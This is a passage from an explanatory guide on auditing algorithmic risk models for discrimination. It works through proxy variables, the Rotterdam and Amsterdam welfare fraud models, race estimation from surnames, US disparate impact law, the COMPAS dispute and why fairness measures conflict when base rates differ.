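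That result provides little evidence about hidden proxies, because the inputs Barach changed included sex and race themselves, and the same rescoring produced the tool's answers and defined which answers were correct. Barach acknowledges that the tool misses any proxy nobody has listed. Correcting the marked decisions narrowed the gap between groups but did not close it, because inputs the test treated as merit, such as education and weekly hours, also carried information about the protected traits.

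Changing one input can also describe a person who could not exist, such as a childless parent or an applicant whose postcode is outside their district. A model's score for such a person may be meaningless, so the reviewer has to change connected inputs together.

### Comparing people who are alike in legitimate respects

The remaining test compares real applicants who differ in ethnicity but share the characteristics that the office may properly consider. If G is the group, C the legitimate characteristics and d = 1 means that the model flags the person, the test asks whether

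P(d = 1 | G = minority, C = c) = P(d = 1 | G = majority, C = c)

Suppose the office regards an income that varies from month to month as a proper reason to check a claim. Among applicants with varying incomes, the model flags 80 of 200 minority applicants (40 percent) and 30 of 100 majority applicants (30 percent). Among those with steady incomes, it flags 140 of 800 minority applicants (17.5 percent) and 110 of 900 majority applicants (12.2 percent). If both groups had the same mix of incomes, the gap between their overall flag rates would be about six points instead of eight, so the difference in income mix explains only about a quarter of the gap.

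The result depends on which characteristics the reviewer lists as legitimate. If the list included district, the gap would disappear, because the model flags 30 percent of both groups inside X and 10 percent of both outside it. The proxy would then pass the test only because the reviewer had assumed it was acceptable. A characteristic that looks legitimate can also reflect past discrimination. For example, minority applicants may have more recorded overpayments because investigators used to search their files more thoroughly. The reviewer should write the list before seeing the results and report the gap with and without each disputed characteristic.

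### The Rotterdam welfare model

Outsiders can rarely run such tests on a government model. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years asking European authorities for access, and only Rotterdam provided its trained model and source code. The city refused to release the training data but accidentally included it in the code of a web page that showed charts.

Rotterdam had built the model with the consultancy Accenture to predict which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients were breaking the rules, deliberately or not. From 2017 to 2021, it used the scores to choose people for investigation, an average of about 1,000 a year. Some only had to provide documents, but investigators visited others at home and reportedly counted toothbrushes.

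The model's 315 inputs included age and gender themselves, as well as neighbourhood, relationships, mental health history and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. About 20 inputs concerned language, which the journalists considered the strongest proxy for ethnicity in the data. The model combined 500 decision trees, each applying up to nine tests to a person's data, so nobody could see the effect of an input by reading the rules.

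The journalists ran two kinds of test, counting a person as flagged if their score was in the top tenth. They first compared groups of real people, such as parents and non-parents. Then they copied the whole dataset, changed one characteristic for everybody in each copy, and scored the copies. For gender, one copy contained only men and the other only women, with everything else the same. They found more than 130 rules connecting inputs (for example, a parent must have at least one child) and changed connected inputs together.

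| Characteristic | Comparing real people | Changing only this characteristic |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch language requirement not passed | Almost twice as likely to be flagged as people who had passed | More than 1.5 times as likely as people who passed 720 days ago |
| Being a parent | Parents' share of flags almost 1.7 times their share of the data | 1.09 times the expected share of flags, for parents of one child |
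| Being a woman | Average score 0.01 higher than men's | Average score almost 0.02 higher |

The two columns measure different things. Most of the excess among parents came from other things that parents have in common, such as having been in a relationship. The model penalised being a woman, but women's other characteristics partly offset the penalty, so a simple comparison of averages understated it.

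When the journalists changed all the inputs on Dutch proficiency together, people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch. This combined effect was larger than the effect of the language requirement alone, and a reviewer who changed one language input at a time would have missed it. Age had the strongest influence. Changing it alone moved the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, and the youngest people scored highest. The training data contained only 52 people under 27, but a representative sample would have had about 880.

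These results show how the model used the inputs, but not whether the higher scores were correct. Rotterdam withheld the outcomes of past investigations, so Lighthouse Reports could not check whether people with poor Dutch broke the rules more often. Even if the records had shown such a difference, it might have come from whom investigators had chosen to check. The training data included people chosen through anonymous tips and campaigns aimed at particular groups, and about half of them had broken a rule, compared with 21 percent in a random sample.

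The model's weak performance makes the gaps harder to defend. In the city's own evaluation, it was only 50 percent better than random selection at finding violations. The code contained a script to check whether the model selected too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status, but Rotterdam confirmed that nobody had used it. Other internal checks found bias. The city changed the inputs four times, could not remove the bias and suspended the model in 2021. It later acknowledged that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, but pointed out that some people born in the Netherlands also read poorly. Amsterdam later tried a welfare model with only fifteen inputs.

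### Harm through poverty or language

According to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, selecting people as high-risk because of their language is indirect discrimination by origin. Poverty is not tied to a single protected trait in this way, and equality laws often do not cover it. In Rotterdam, people who had been struggling financially were more than twice as likely to be flagged as people who had not. The model flagged people almost three times as often when Lighthouse Reports gave everyone the characteristics of a mother with money problems as when it gave everyone the opposite characteristics.

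A reviewer who tests only for legally protected traits would miss the effect of money problems, or would notice it only where it also affects women or migrants. The review should therefore include any group that the decision could harm in a distinctive way, such as people in debt, people who read poorly or people without a fixed address. The law may allow the organisation to treat these groups differently, but the organisation still has to decide whether it wants to.

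Poverty may well make mistakes more likely, since someone with three short-term jobs has more changes to report than someone with one permanent job. That would justify a simpler form or a phone call more readily than a home visit. Poverty is also a weak reason to suspect someone on welfare, since almost everyone applies because they lack money.

### When nobody has recorded the trait

Comparing groups requires knowing who belongs to them, and many organisations do not record ethnicity. US lenders often estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname and address. Suppose 40 percent of people with a certain surname belong to the minority, and a person with that name lives in district X, home to 60 percent of the minority and 20 percent of the majority. The method multiplies the figures for each group:

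- minority: 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24
- majority: 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12

The probability that this person belongs to the minority is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.12), or 67 percent. For someone with the same name outside X, it is 25 percent. The calculation assumes that, within each group, people's names are unrelated to where they live. It works badly for people whose surname comes from a spouse or from one side of a mixed family.

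Mistakes in assigning people to groups can make a gap look smaller or larger than it is. In the benefits office's example, the real flag rates are 22 and 14 percent, a gap of eight points. If the office puts a random fifth of each group in the wrong group, it will measure 20.4 and 15.6 percent, a gap of only 4.8 points. If it counts everyone in X as minority and everyone else as majority, it will measure 30 and 10 percent, a gap of 20 points. This second gap is too large because the office assigns people to groups by whether they are in X, which also drives the model's flags.

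Using the probabilities as weights helps. The office counts each person in X as three quarters of a minority applicant and one quarter of a majority applicant, and each person elsewhere as one third and two thirds. This gives the correct rates, 22 and 14 percent, but only because the model treats neighbours of different ethnicity alike. If it flagged 35 percent of minority applicants and 15 percent of majority applicants in X, the real rates would be 25 and 11 percent. The office would still calculate 22 and 14, because an estimate based on address cannot detect discrimination between people in the same area.

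Asking people is more accurate. The office can put the question on a separate, voluntary form, store the answers apart from the case files and use them only for evaluation, as the auditors of the Latin American child-welfare model recommended for indigenous status. A sample can be enough. With 400 people from each group, an eight-point gap would have a standard error of about 2.7 points, small enough to distinguish the gap from chance. But people who distrust the office may be the least willing to answer, so the sample may leave out some of those most at risk.

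Black and colleagues found that an accepted way of estimating race gives lenders a reason not to ask applicants about race. Mortgage applicants may state their race, but lenders generally lack this information for other loans. Lenders have no comparable way to estimate disability and many other traits, so they mostly test for race and sex.

Many lenders also withhold race data from the people who build the models, because they fear that using it would itself be discrimination. One engineer described modellers who were told to change a model but did not know what to change because they could not see the test results. Another lender gives modellers a tool that reports disparities without revealing anyone's race. The lender limits the number of runs because someone who tried 150 versions of a model could work out the hidden information from the results. Some lenders have begun to use a better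 arrangement, in which one team both builds and tests the model but keeps the two steps separate.

### When a correlated input is justified

An input can be proper even if it correlates with ethnicity. Almost every useful fact about people's lives is more common in some groups than others. Minority applicants may move house more often, for example, and moving may cause wrong payments because people forget to report a new rent. Removing the number of recent moves from the model would then make it worse at finding these errors.

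To check whether an input does more than reveal the trait, the reviewer can test whether it predicts the outcome within each group. Suppose 12 percent of minority applicants and 6 percent of majority applicants have a wrong payment, wherever they live. The rate in district X is 10.5 percent, compared with 8 percent elsewhere, because more minority applicants live there. District then predicts wrong payments across all applicants but not within either group. The number of moves would pass this test if people who moved often had more wrong payments in both groups. Passing is not enough to justify an input, because the records may be biased and staff should still be able to explain why the input is connected to wrong payments.

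US law divides the question in two. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, and *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) includes in it algorithms that explicitly use a protected trait, or a proxy for one, to treat groups differently. Disparate impact concerns neutral-looking practices that disproportionately harm a group, and needs no proof of intent. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) describes the three steps that courts generally follow in employment cases:

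1. The person suing shows that the practice affects a protected group differently.
2. The employer can answer that the practice serves an important and legitimate business goal.
3. The person suing can still win by showing that another practice would serve the goal with less disparate impact, and that the employer could have found it without undue hardship.

A proxy can therefore be lawful if it serves a genuine purpose and no less harmful alternative would achieve it. European law has a similar concept, indirect discrimination. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) criticises this concept for offering no clear-cut rule.

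Federal agencies in the US have been abandoning disparate impact. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* traces the change to an executive order of April 2025. A year later the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed a test of discriminatory effects, dating from 1977, from its credit rules. CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate impact claims. Courts have consistently found that it does, according to Black and colleagues. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* calls it unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate impact, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

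The doctrine still matters to anyone reviewing a model. Two civil rights and community development groups sued over the credit rule in October 2026 (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). Claims also remain possible under the Fair Housing Act, which covers most home loans, and under some state laws, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). It is also sensible to ask whether a less harmful model would do the same job, whatever the law requires.

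### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Because training involves chance, there is often another model that is about as accurate but has a smaller gap between groups. Training twice on different random selections of the same records can produce two models that are about equally accurate but select different people. Developers can therefore train many models, discard those that are not accurate enough, and keep the one with the smallest gap.

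The search could go on forever, so a developer needs a reason to stop. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, treat this as a comparison of costs and benefits. If training another model costs c and reducing the gap by one unit is worth b, the developer can stop when

expected reduction in the gap from one more model ≤ c / b

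For example, if a model costs $200 to train and the lender values each percentage point of reduction in the gap at $10,000, the lender should stop training models when the next one is likely to reduce the gap by less than 0.02 points. The lender cannot know this expected reduction, but the researchers' method calculates an upper limit for it from the models trained so far. A lender could show the result to a court as evidence that it had searched long enough. On public credit and housing data, the gain from each additional model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and sometimes after fewer than ten.

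The method only repeats one training procedure with the same inputs and target, so it can't show whether a different input or a better target could have reduced the gap much further. The best of many models will also look better on the test records than it really is, because the developer chose it partly for results that were due to chance. The developer should measure its gap again on new records.

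The law does not specify how much accuracy a firm must give up to reduce a disparity. Hays and colleagues note that the US housing department said in 2020 that firms need not accept materially greater costs, and in 2023 that some added cost does not rule out an alternative. In practice, managers decide. Black and colleagues learned of some lenders that train thousands of candidate models and accept a loss of 1 or 2 percent in performance. Others accept none, and one interviewee described modellers who treated a change of 0.000001 in the AUC as meaningful. Another interviewee asked why lenders let a model's performance fall by 2.5 or 5 percent before retraining it but would not accept the same loss to reduce a disparity.

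Refusing any loss of accuracy also assumes that the recorded outcome is the right one to predict. One lender told the researchers that it considered a model low-risk if the predicted default rate for each group matched that group's past rate. That comparison can't reveal a problem in the records.

### When an informative input makes predictions worse

Adding an input to a model can improve its predictions of the proxy target but worsen its predictions of the construct. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that this can happen when the target has label bias, meaning that its errors differ systematically between groups. Including every available input can therefore backfire, although developers often do it on the assumption that the software will ignore useless ones.

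Their main example is a model for judges that uses arrests as a measure of crime. Imagine two people with three past arrests each. Police make an arrest for one in two offences where the first person lives and one in four where the second lives, so the first has probably committed six offences and the second twelve. Suppose that later behaviour moves partway back to the average, so that the first goes on to commit seven offences and the second ten. Police will then arrest the first person 3.5 times on average and the second 2.5 times. A model that uses neighbourhood as an input will correctly predict more arrests for the first person, even though that person commits fewer crimes.

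The researchers represent this with a causal diagram, in which each arrow runs from a cause to an effect:

| Arrow | Strength |
|---|---|
| Neighbourhood (Z) → past arrests and future arrests | α |
| Neighbourhood (Z) → past behaviour and future behaviour | β |
| Behaviour → arrests in the same period | γ |

Past and future behaviour are also correlated for reasons other than neighbourhood, with strength δ. The model sees only the neighbourhood and past arrests.

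In the notation used earlier for label bias, Y is the construct, here future crime, and Y′ is the proxy target, here future arrests. X stands for the inputs the model already has. The rule is to leave out an input Z if, among people with the same X, it is on average related to Y and Y′ in opposite directions:

sign of E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] = −sign of E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)]

Leaving Z out is also better if its average relationship with Y, given X, is zero. This holds when the prediction is linear in Z and performance is measured by average squared error.

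The supplement to Zanger-Tishler (2024) shows that if neighbourhood does not affect behaviour (β = 0), its relationship with future crime among people with equal arrest records is −αγδ. When α, γ and δ are all 0.4, this is −0.064, while the corresponding figure for future arrests is +0.31. Because the signs are opposite, neighbourhood should be left out of the model.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In this linear model, the paper's equations imply that leaving neighbourhood out improves the predictions whenever its remaining relationship with crime is less than half its remaining relationship with arrests. With the same strengths, this holds for β up to about 0.38. Including neighbourhood can therefore make the predictions worse even when it affects crime.

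Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then used 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county. One model used age, past arrests and whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area, and a simpler one left out the area. Nobody knows who committed further crimes, so the researchers simulated reoffending under a range of assumptions. The simpler model was better if people in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age with the same number of arrests. The model that included the area was better if they were sufficiently more likely to offend. The researchers could not tell from the simulations which assumption was true of the county.

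A second experiment did have a measure of the construct. The researchers trained two models to predict medical costs, using the synthetic version of the records from the health-cost study. One model had 150 inputs, and the other had 128 because it left out past costs and demographic information. At every programme size they tried, the 128-input model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases in the following year, and it enrolled more Black patients. The 150-input model predicted costs better, so a reviewer who compared the models only on that measure would have preferred it.

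More inputs are still better if the errors in the target are random and unrelated to the inputs. In the earlier example, tenants and homeowners had equally many wrong payments, but investigators missed more of the homeowners', so removing the input for renting would improve the predictions. If tenants really had more wrong payments, removing it would make the predictions worse. The office's files look the same in both cases, so the office would have to re-examine a sample before deciding whether to remove the input.

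## Comparing error rates between groups

The reviewer compares the model's mistakes in different groups to find out who is harmed when it is wrong, since checking the inputs shows only what the model relies on. There are several reasonable ways to count mistakes, and which group fares worse can depend on the one the reviewer uses.

Amsterdam ran into this disagreement with Smart Check, a welfare model with fifteen inputs that it began designing in 2019. Caseworkers screen every welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city finds no wrongdoing in more than half of these investigations. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening, flag fewer people and be right more often. Its inputs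 included an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxy variables such as postcodes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, and it flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

Rotterdam had refused to release its training data, but Amsterdam gave journalists the model and ran their tests on its own records. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version of the model:

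| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.58 percent | 53.04 percent |
| False discovery rate: wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.60 percent | 33.33 percent |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.70 percent | 17.68 percent |
| False positive rate: wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.86 percent | 43.88 percent |

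The model erred more against Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate. Four in ten of their flags were wrong, compared with one in three for non-Dutch applicants. The other three measures show more error against non-Dutch applicants. The relative gap is widest in the false positive rate. Among applicants whose papers were in order, the model flagged 44 percent of those who were non-Dutch and 26 percent of those who were Dutch.

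The published figures are enough to work out how many applications in each group deserved investigation. Wrongly flagged people were 13.70 percent of all Dutch applicants and 25.86 percent of the Dutch applicants who needed no investigation. The second group must therefore be 13.70 / 25.86, or 53 percent, of all Dutch applicants, which leaves a base rate of 47 percent. The same calculation for non-Dutch applicants (17.68 / 43.88) gives a base rate of 60 percent. Everything else follows by subtraction:

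| Share of all applicants in the group | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 20.9 percent | 35.4 percent |
| Wrongly flagged | 13.7 percent | 17.7 percent |
| Missed | 26.1 percent | 24.3 percent |
| Rightly left alone | 39.3 percent | 22.6 percent |

Among non-Dutch applicants, those wrongly flagged are a small share of everyone flagged, because so many other flags were right, but a large share of the people with nothing wrong, because there were fewer such people.

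### Why the measures cannot all be equal

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reduced this pattern to one equation. Let p be a group's base rate, D the detection rate and P the precision, which is the share of flags that are right (one minus the false discovery rate). As shares of the whole group:

- rightly flagged = p × D
- all flagged = p × D / P, because the rightly flagged are a fraction P of everyone flagged
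- wrongly flagged = p × D × (1 − P) / P

The false positive rate divides the wrongly flagged by the people without the outcome, who are 1 − p of the group:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − P) / P × D

The three factors multiply to 0.888 × 0.656 × 0.444 = 0.259 for Dutch applicants and 1.482 × 0.500 × 0.592 = 0.439 for non-Dutch applicants. Both results match the published rates, but this is only a test of consistency, since the base rates came from the same figures. The difference in base rates is enough to produce nearly the whole gap. If the model had had the same precision and detection rate for both groups as it had for Dutch applicants, the false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants would still have been 43 percent.

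If two groups have different base rates, no model can have the same precision, detection rate and false positive rate in both, unless all its flags are right or all are wrong. Any two of the three can be equal. Amsterdam could in principle have given both groups the Dutch false positive rate and detection rate, but then 28 percent of non-Dutch flags would have been wrong, compared with 40 percent of Dutch flags. If precision and detection rate are equal, thetwo groups can't be flagged at the same rate, because the share of a group that is flagged is its base rate times the detection rate, divided by the precision.

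A similar conflict affects the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that three conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly. The conditions are that the scores are calibrated within each group, that people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups, and that people without the outcome also have the same average score in both groups.

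The core of the argument is short. In a calibrated model, a group's average score equals its base rate. If people with the outcome score x on average and people without it score y, then

p = p × x + (1 − p) × y, so y / (1 − x) = p / (1 − p)

Two groups with the same x and y must therefore have the same p, unless x is 1 and y is 0. Suppose that, with Amsterdam's base rates, applicants who deserved investigation had an average score of 0.70 in both groups. Applicants who did not deserve it would then have to average 0.27 in the Dutch group and 0.44 in the non-Dutch group. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that even approximately satisfying the conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The result holds for any method of scoring, so replacing the model with a panel of officials would not avoid it.

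A more accurate model can improve every measure at once, although the equation rules out making every measure equal across groups. A perfect model would flag 47 percent of Dutch and 60 percent of non-Dutch applicants. It would close the gaps in false positive rate and false discovery rate, and narrow the gap in flag rates from 18 points to 13. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the conflict between measures when it compares the problem to whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another.

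### The COMPAS dispute

These theorems grew out of an argument about COMPAS, the tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In May 2016 the newsroom ProPublica published Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), *Machine Bias*, an investigation of scores from Broward County, Florida. The reporters checked whether police had arrested each defendant again within two years, and counted a medium or high score as a flag. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the full counts, from which these figures come:

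| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51 percent | 39 percent |
| False positive rate | 45 percent | 23 percent |
| Rated low risk, among those arrested again | 28 percent | 48 percent |
| Precision | 63 percent | 59 percent |

ProPublica focused on the second and third rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated a risk, and among defendants who did reoffend, the tool underrated white ones more often. The developer, Northpointe, analysed the same data and rejected the conclusion of racial bias. Its *Response to ProPublica* relied instead on "accuracy equity", meaning a similar AUC for both groups, and "predictive parity", meaning similar precision.

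Both sides had their figures right, and Chouldechova's equation shows why their findings could both be true. By that equation, if COMPAS had had the same precision and detection rate for white defendants as for Black ones, the false positive rates would still have been 27 percent for white defendants and 45 percent for Black defendants. Some critics had objected that ProPublica set the bar for a flag too low, but Chouldechova also found a large imbalance at a much higher cut-off. The equation can't be used to settle which findings matter more, and the calculation relies on arrest records, although arrests are a doubtful measure of crime.

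### Who bears the cost of an error

To choose between the measures, it helps to ask what happens after a flag. Chouldechova worked this out for a simple sentencing rule that gives everyone rated high risk a longer penalty than everyone rated low risk. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference between two groups is

extra penalty × (one group's false positive rate − the other's)

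If a high score meant 30 extra days in jail, then at the Broward false positive rates, Black defendants who never reoffended would spend an average of 6.4 more days in jail than white defendants who never reoffended. This difference depends on the false positive rates and not on the gap in precision, so the false positive rate is the relevant measure for people who face a burden despite having done nothing wrong.

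When flagged people receive help, missed cases matter most, so a hospital that offers extra care should look first at detection rates. In Broward, a support programme offered only to defendants with medium or high scores would have missed nearly half of the white defendants who were later arrested. In a fraud check, the public mainly bears the cost of a missed case, though Amsterdam also wanted to keep residents from receiving money they would later have to repay.

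The false discovery rate matters most to the people who use the flags. Investigators waste time on wrong flags, and if the flags for one group are less reliable, investigators have a reason to take those flags less seriously. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly argue that when a score is poorly calibrated and means different things in two groups, a decision-maker has an incentive to treat people with that score differently depending on their group. A Dutch applicant in Amsterdam could also reasonably ask why the city should investigate people like him based on flags that are wrong more often.

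Comparing flag rates makes sense if the investigation itself is the harm. A home visit may be as humiliating for someone who forgot to declare a small savings account as for someone whose papers were perfect. Flag rates are also easier to use because they don't depend on anyone's judgment about which flags were right.

The false positive share measures the burden of mistaken investigations on a group as a whole. An organisation can calculate it from the results of flagged cases and the number of applicants in each group, without knowing which unflagged applicants should have been investigated. But even when two groups have equal shares, innocent people in one can be more likely to be flagged than those in the other. If Smart Check had wrongly flagged 13.70 percent of all applicants in each group, an innocent non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34 percent chance of being flagged, compared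 with 26 percent for an innocent Dutch applicant.

### One threshold and different error rates

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) raises a more basic objection to most of these comparisons, arguing that error rates can differ between groups even when the organisation holds everyone to the same standard.

They begin with the threshold. Suppose the benefits office thinks that preventing a wrong payment is worth four times the harm of an investigation. Investigating someone whose risk is r then does more good than harm if 4 × r is at least 1, so the office should flag anyone with a risk of 25 percent or more, whichever group they belong to. Now suppose that it knows everyone's risk correctly, and that applicants in two groups have a risk of either 10 or 40 percent:

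| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a 10 percent risk (not flagged) | 800 | 600 |
| Applicants with a 40 percent risk (flagged) | 200 | 400 |
| Rightly flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 120 | 240 |
| False positive rate | 120 / 840 = 14 percent | 240 / 780 = 31 percent |
| False discovery rate | 60 percent | 60 percent |

The false positive rate in group B is more than twice that in group A, although the office treats people with the same risk identically. The gap comes entirely from the different mix of risks in each group. To remove it without changing anything for group A, the office would have to investigate fewer than half of the 400 higher-risk people in group B while still investigating all 200 such people in group A.

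Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Discrimination appears at the margin, when an organisation applies a lower threshold to one group, but an error rate averages over everyone on one side of the threshold, including people far from it. The false discovery rate has the same defect, and is equal between the groups in this example only because everyone above the threshold has the same risk. Amsterdam applied the same threshold of 0.56 to all applicants, so neither the gap against Dutch applicants nor the gaps against non-Dutch applicants show that the city held anyone to a stricter standard.

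Corbett-Davies and Goel applied the argument to the Broward records, predicting arrests for violent offences. Of the defendants, 21 percent of Black and 12 percent of white people were later arrested for such an offence. If society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, the best threshold is again 25 percent. Equalising false positive rates with the least loss of overall benefit requires thresholds of 17 percent for white defendants and 31 percent for Black defendants. The paper's text gives the lower figure to Black defendants, but this must be a slip, because a lower threshold would raise their false positive rate, and the discussion that follows describes the rule as too strict for white defendants. Under these thresholds, the court would jail some white defendants who pose too little risk to justify it and release some Black defendants who pose more, whose victims would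 often come from the same neighbourhoods as they do.

A group's false positive rate can fall because the model has become worse at predicting that group's outcomes. The researchers deliberately made Black defendants' scores less informative by replacing the scores of low-risk and high-risk people with their average. The two groups' false positive rates became equal only when the AUC for Black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than chance. In the example above, the office could give everyone in group B the group's average risk of 22 percent. Nobody in the group would then reach the threshold, and its false positive rate would be zero.

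Patients can benefit from being flagged by a model, as in diabetes screening. *Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) considers screening that benefits a typical patient whose risk of diabetes is above 1.5 percent. With that threshold, doctors would fail to screen 1.7 percent of white patients who have diabetes but under 0.1 percent of Asian patients who have it. Thresholds of 0.9 percent for white patients and 2.5 percent for Asian patients would bring both figures to 0.7 percent. However, some white patients would then be tested unnecessarily, and some Asian patients who would have benefited from a test would not get one.

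### Using the gaps as a diagnostic

These examples are convincing against a rule that error rates must always be equal. Idaho legislators considered a bill that would have required equal error rates from pretrial risk tools, but it never passed. In an expanded version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) cite the bill as a sign of how far these error-rate measures had spread.

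But a reviewer can measure error rates without requiring them to be equal. Kleinberg and colleagues think calibration is crucial for a risk tool, but add that it may still be important to know that its errors are unbalanced. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept error rates as a useful audit measure where there is no reason to expect one group's cases to be harder. For example, speech recognition systems made twice as many errors in transcribing Black speakers as white speakers, probably because the training recordings contained too few Black speakers. Where risk itself differs between groups, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues see limited diagnostic value in error rates.

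Comparing error rates still has some value, because the defence of unequal error rates rests on assumptions that a reviewer can test. One assumption is that the recorded base rates are accurate. Amsterdam admitted that deciding which applications deserved investigation involved subjective judgment. Suppose the true base rate was 47 percent in both groups, and the recorded rate was higher for non-Dutch applicants only because caseworkers had wrongly marked 13 percent of them as needing investigation. If the model flagged these people as often as other non-Dutch applicants marked for investigation, 48 percent of its non-Dutch flags would have been wrong. Non-Dutch applicants would then have done worse than Dutch applicants on the only measure that had favoured them.

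Another assumption is that the scores reflect what the organisation could know about each person. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves show that calibration does not guarantee this. A bank that judged applicants only by postcode could have perfectly calibrated scores and still turn away creditworthy Black applicants who live in areas with many defaults. When one group has a high false positive rate, the reviewer should therefore ask whether an available fact would separate the people wrongly flagged from those rightly flagged. In group B, a recent payslip might show which of the 400 flagged applicants had reported their income correctly.

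The argument for a single threshold also rests on the assumption that an error harms everyone equally. Corbett-Davies and Goel allow that different thresholds may be justified where the harm differs, or where decisions affect other people. Since a delayed payment harms families without savings more, a group with many such families might deserve a higher threshold or a gentler check.

A gap that remains after all these questions still leaves some people worse off. A member of group B whose claim is in order is twice as likely to be investigated because other people with similar records made mistakes, and the accuracy of the scores does not make the investigation any easier for her. The office can reduce that burden without changing anyone's score, for instance by telephoning flagged applicants before it sends an investigator.

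The reviewer should report all the measures for each group, along with the base rates, and use the equation to see how much of a false positive gap the base rates could produce on their own. The organisation should choose its main measure before it sees the results, so that nobody is tempted to pick the one that looks best. It should also compare the model with the procedure it would replace, as Amsterdam did but few others do.

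### Amsterdam's choice and its correction

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share. Its officials reasoned that an unjustified investigation harms the applicant and that this harm should be spread evenly across groups. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it focused too much on the efficiency of the predictions. The choice was defensible, but for the reason given earlier, it left non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong more likely to be flagged than their Dutch counterparts.

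For the first bias test, in May 2022, the city ran the model on the previous year's applications, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was about 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Caseworkers, by contrast, erred more often on applications from women and Dutch nationals.

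The developers responded by reweighting the training data, which makes some past cases count for more than others. In a common version, each case's weight is the number of cases with the same group and outcome that there would be if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the actual number. Suppose 250 of 500 Western applicants and 300 of 500 non-Western applicants in the files deserved investigation. If nationality made no difference, there would be 275 in each group.

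| | Number of files | Number if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, deserved investigation | 250 | 275 | 1.10 |
| Non-Western, deserved investigation | 300 | 275 | 0.92 |
| Western, did not | 250 | 225 | 0.90 |
| Non-Western, did not | 200 | 225 | 1.13 |

Amsterdam's weights went in these directions and gave both groups the same base rate, so the software gains much less by using inputs that merely reveal nationality. Whether this makes the predictions better or worse depends on why the groups differed. If caseworkers had been too suspicious of non-Western applicants, the weights partly correct for that. If the difference was real, the model will underestimate risk in one group and overestimate it in the other, which Corbett-Davies and Goel warn against.

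The correction worked by the city's measure, giving Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. The city stated in *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

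Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting substantially widened the gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The developers had not tried to correct other differences, and men were still as likely as before to be wrongly flagged. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than people without children, and reweighting widened that gap too, though this was not mathematically necessary. The city had missed this because its bias analysis did not consider whether applicants had children. Changing the weights changes how the model uses every input, so a reviewer has to repeat all the group comparisons after a correction, including those for groups that nobody meant to affect.

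### The 2023 pilot

In mid-2023, the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation.

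Part of the failure has a clear explanation. More than half of the training files were cases that deserved investigation, because the city had taken them from past investigations. In ordinary practice, caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people. A model trained on the first population will give scores that are far too high in the second. If the only difference between them were the base rate, the correct adjustment would be

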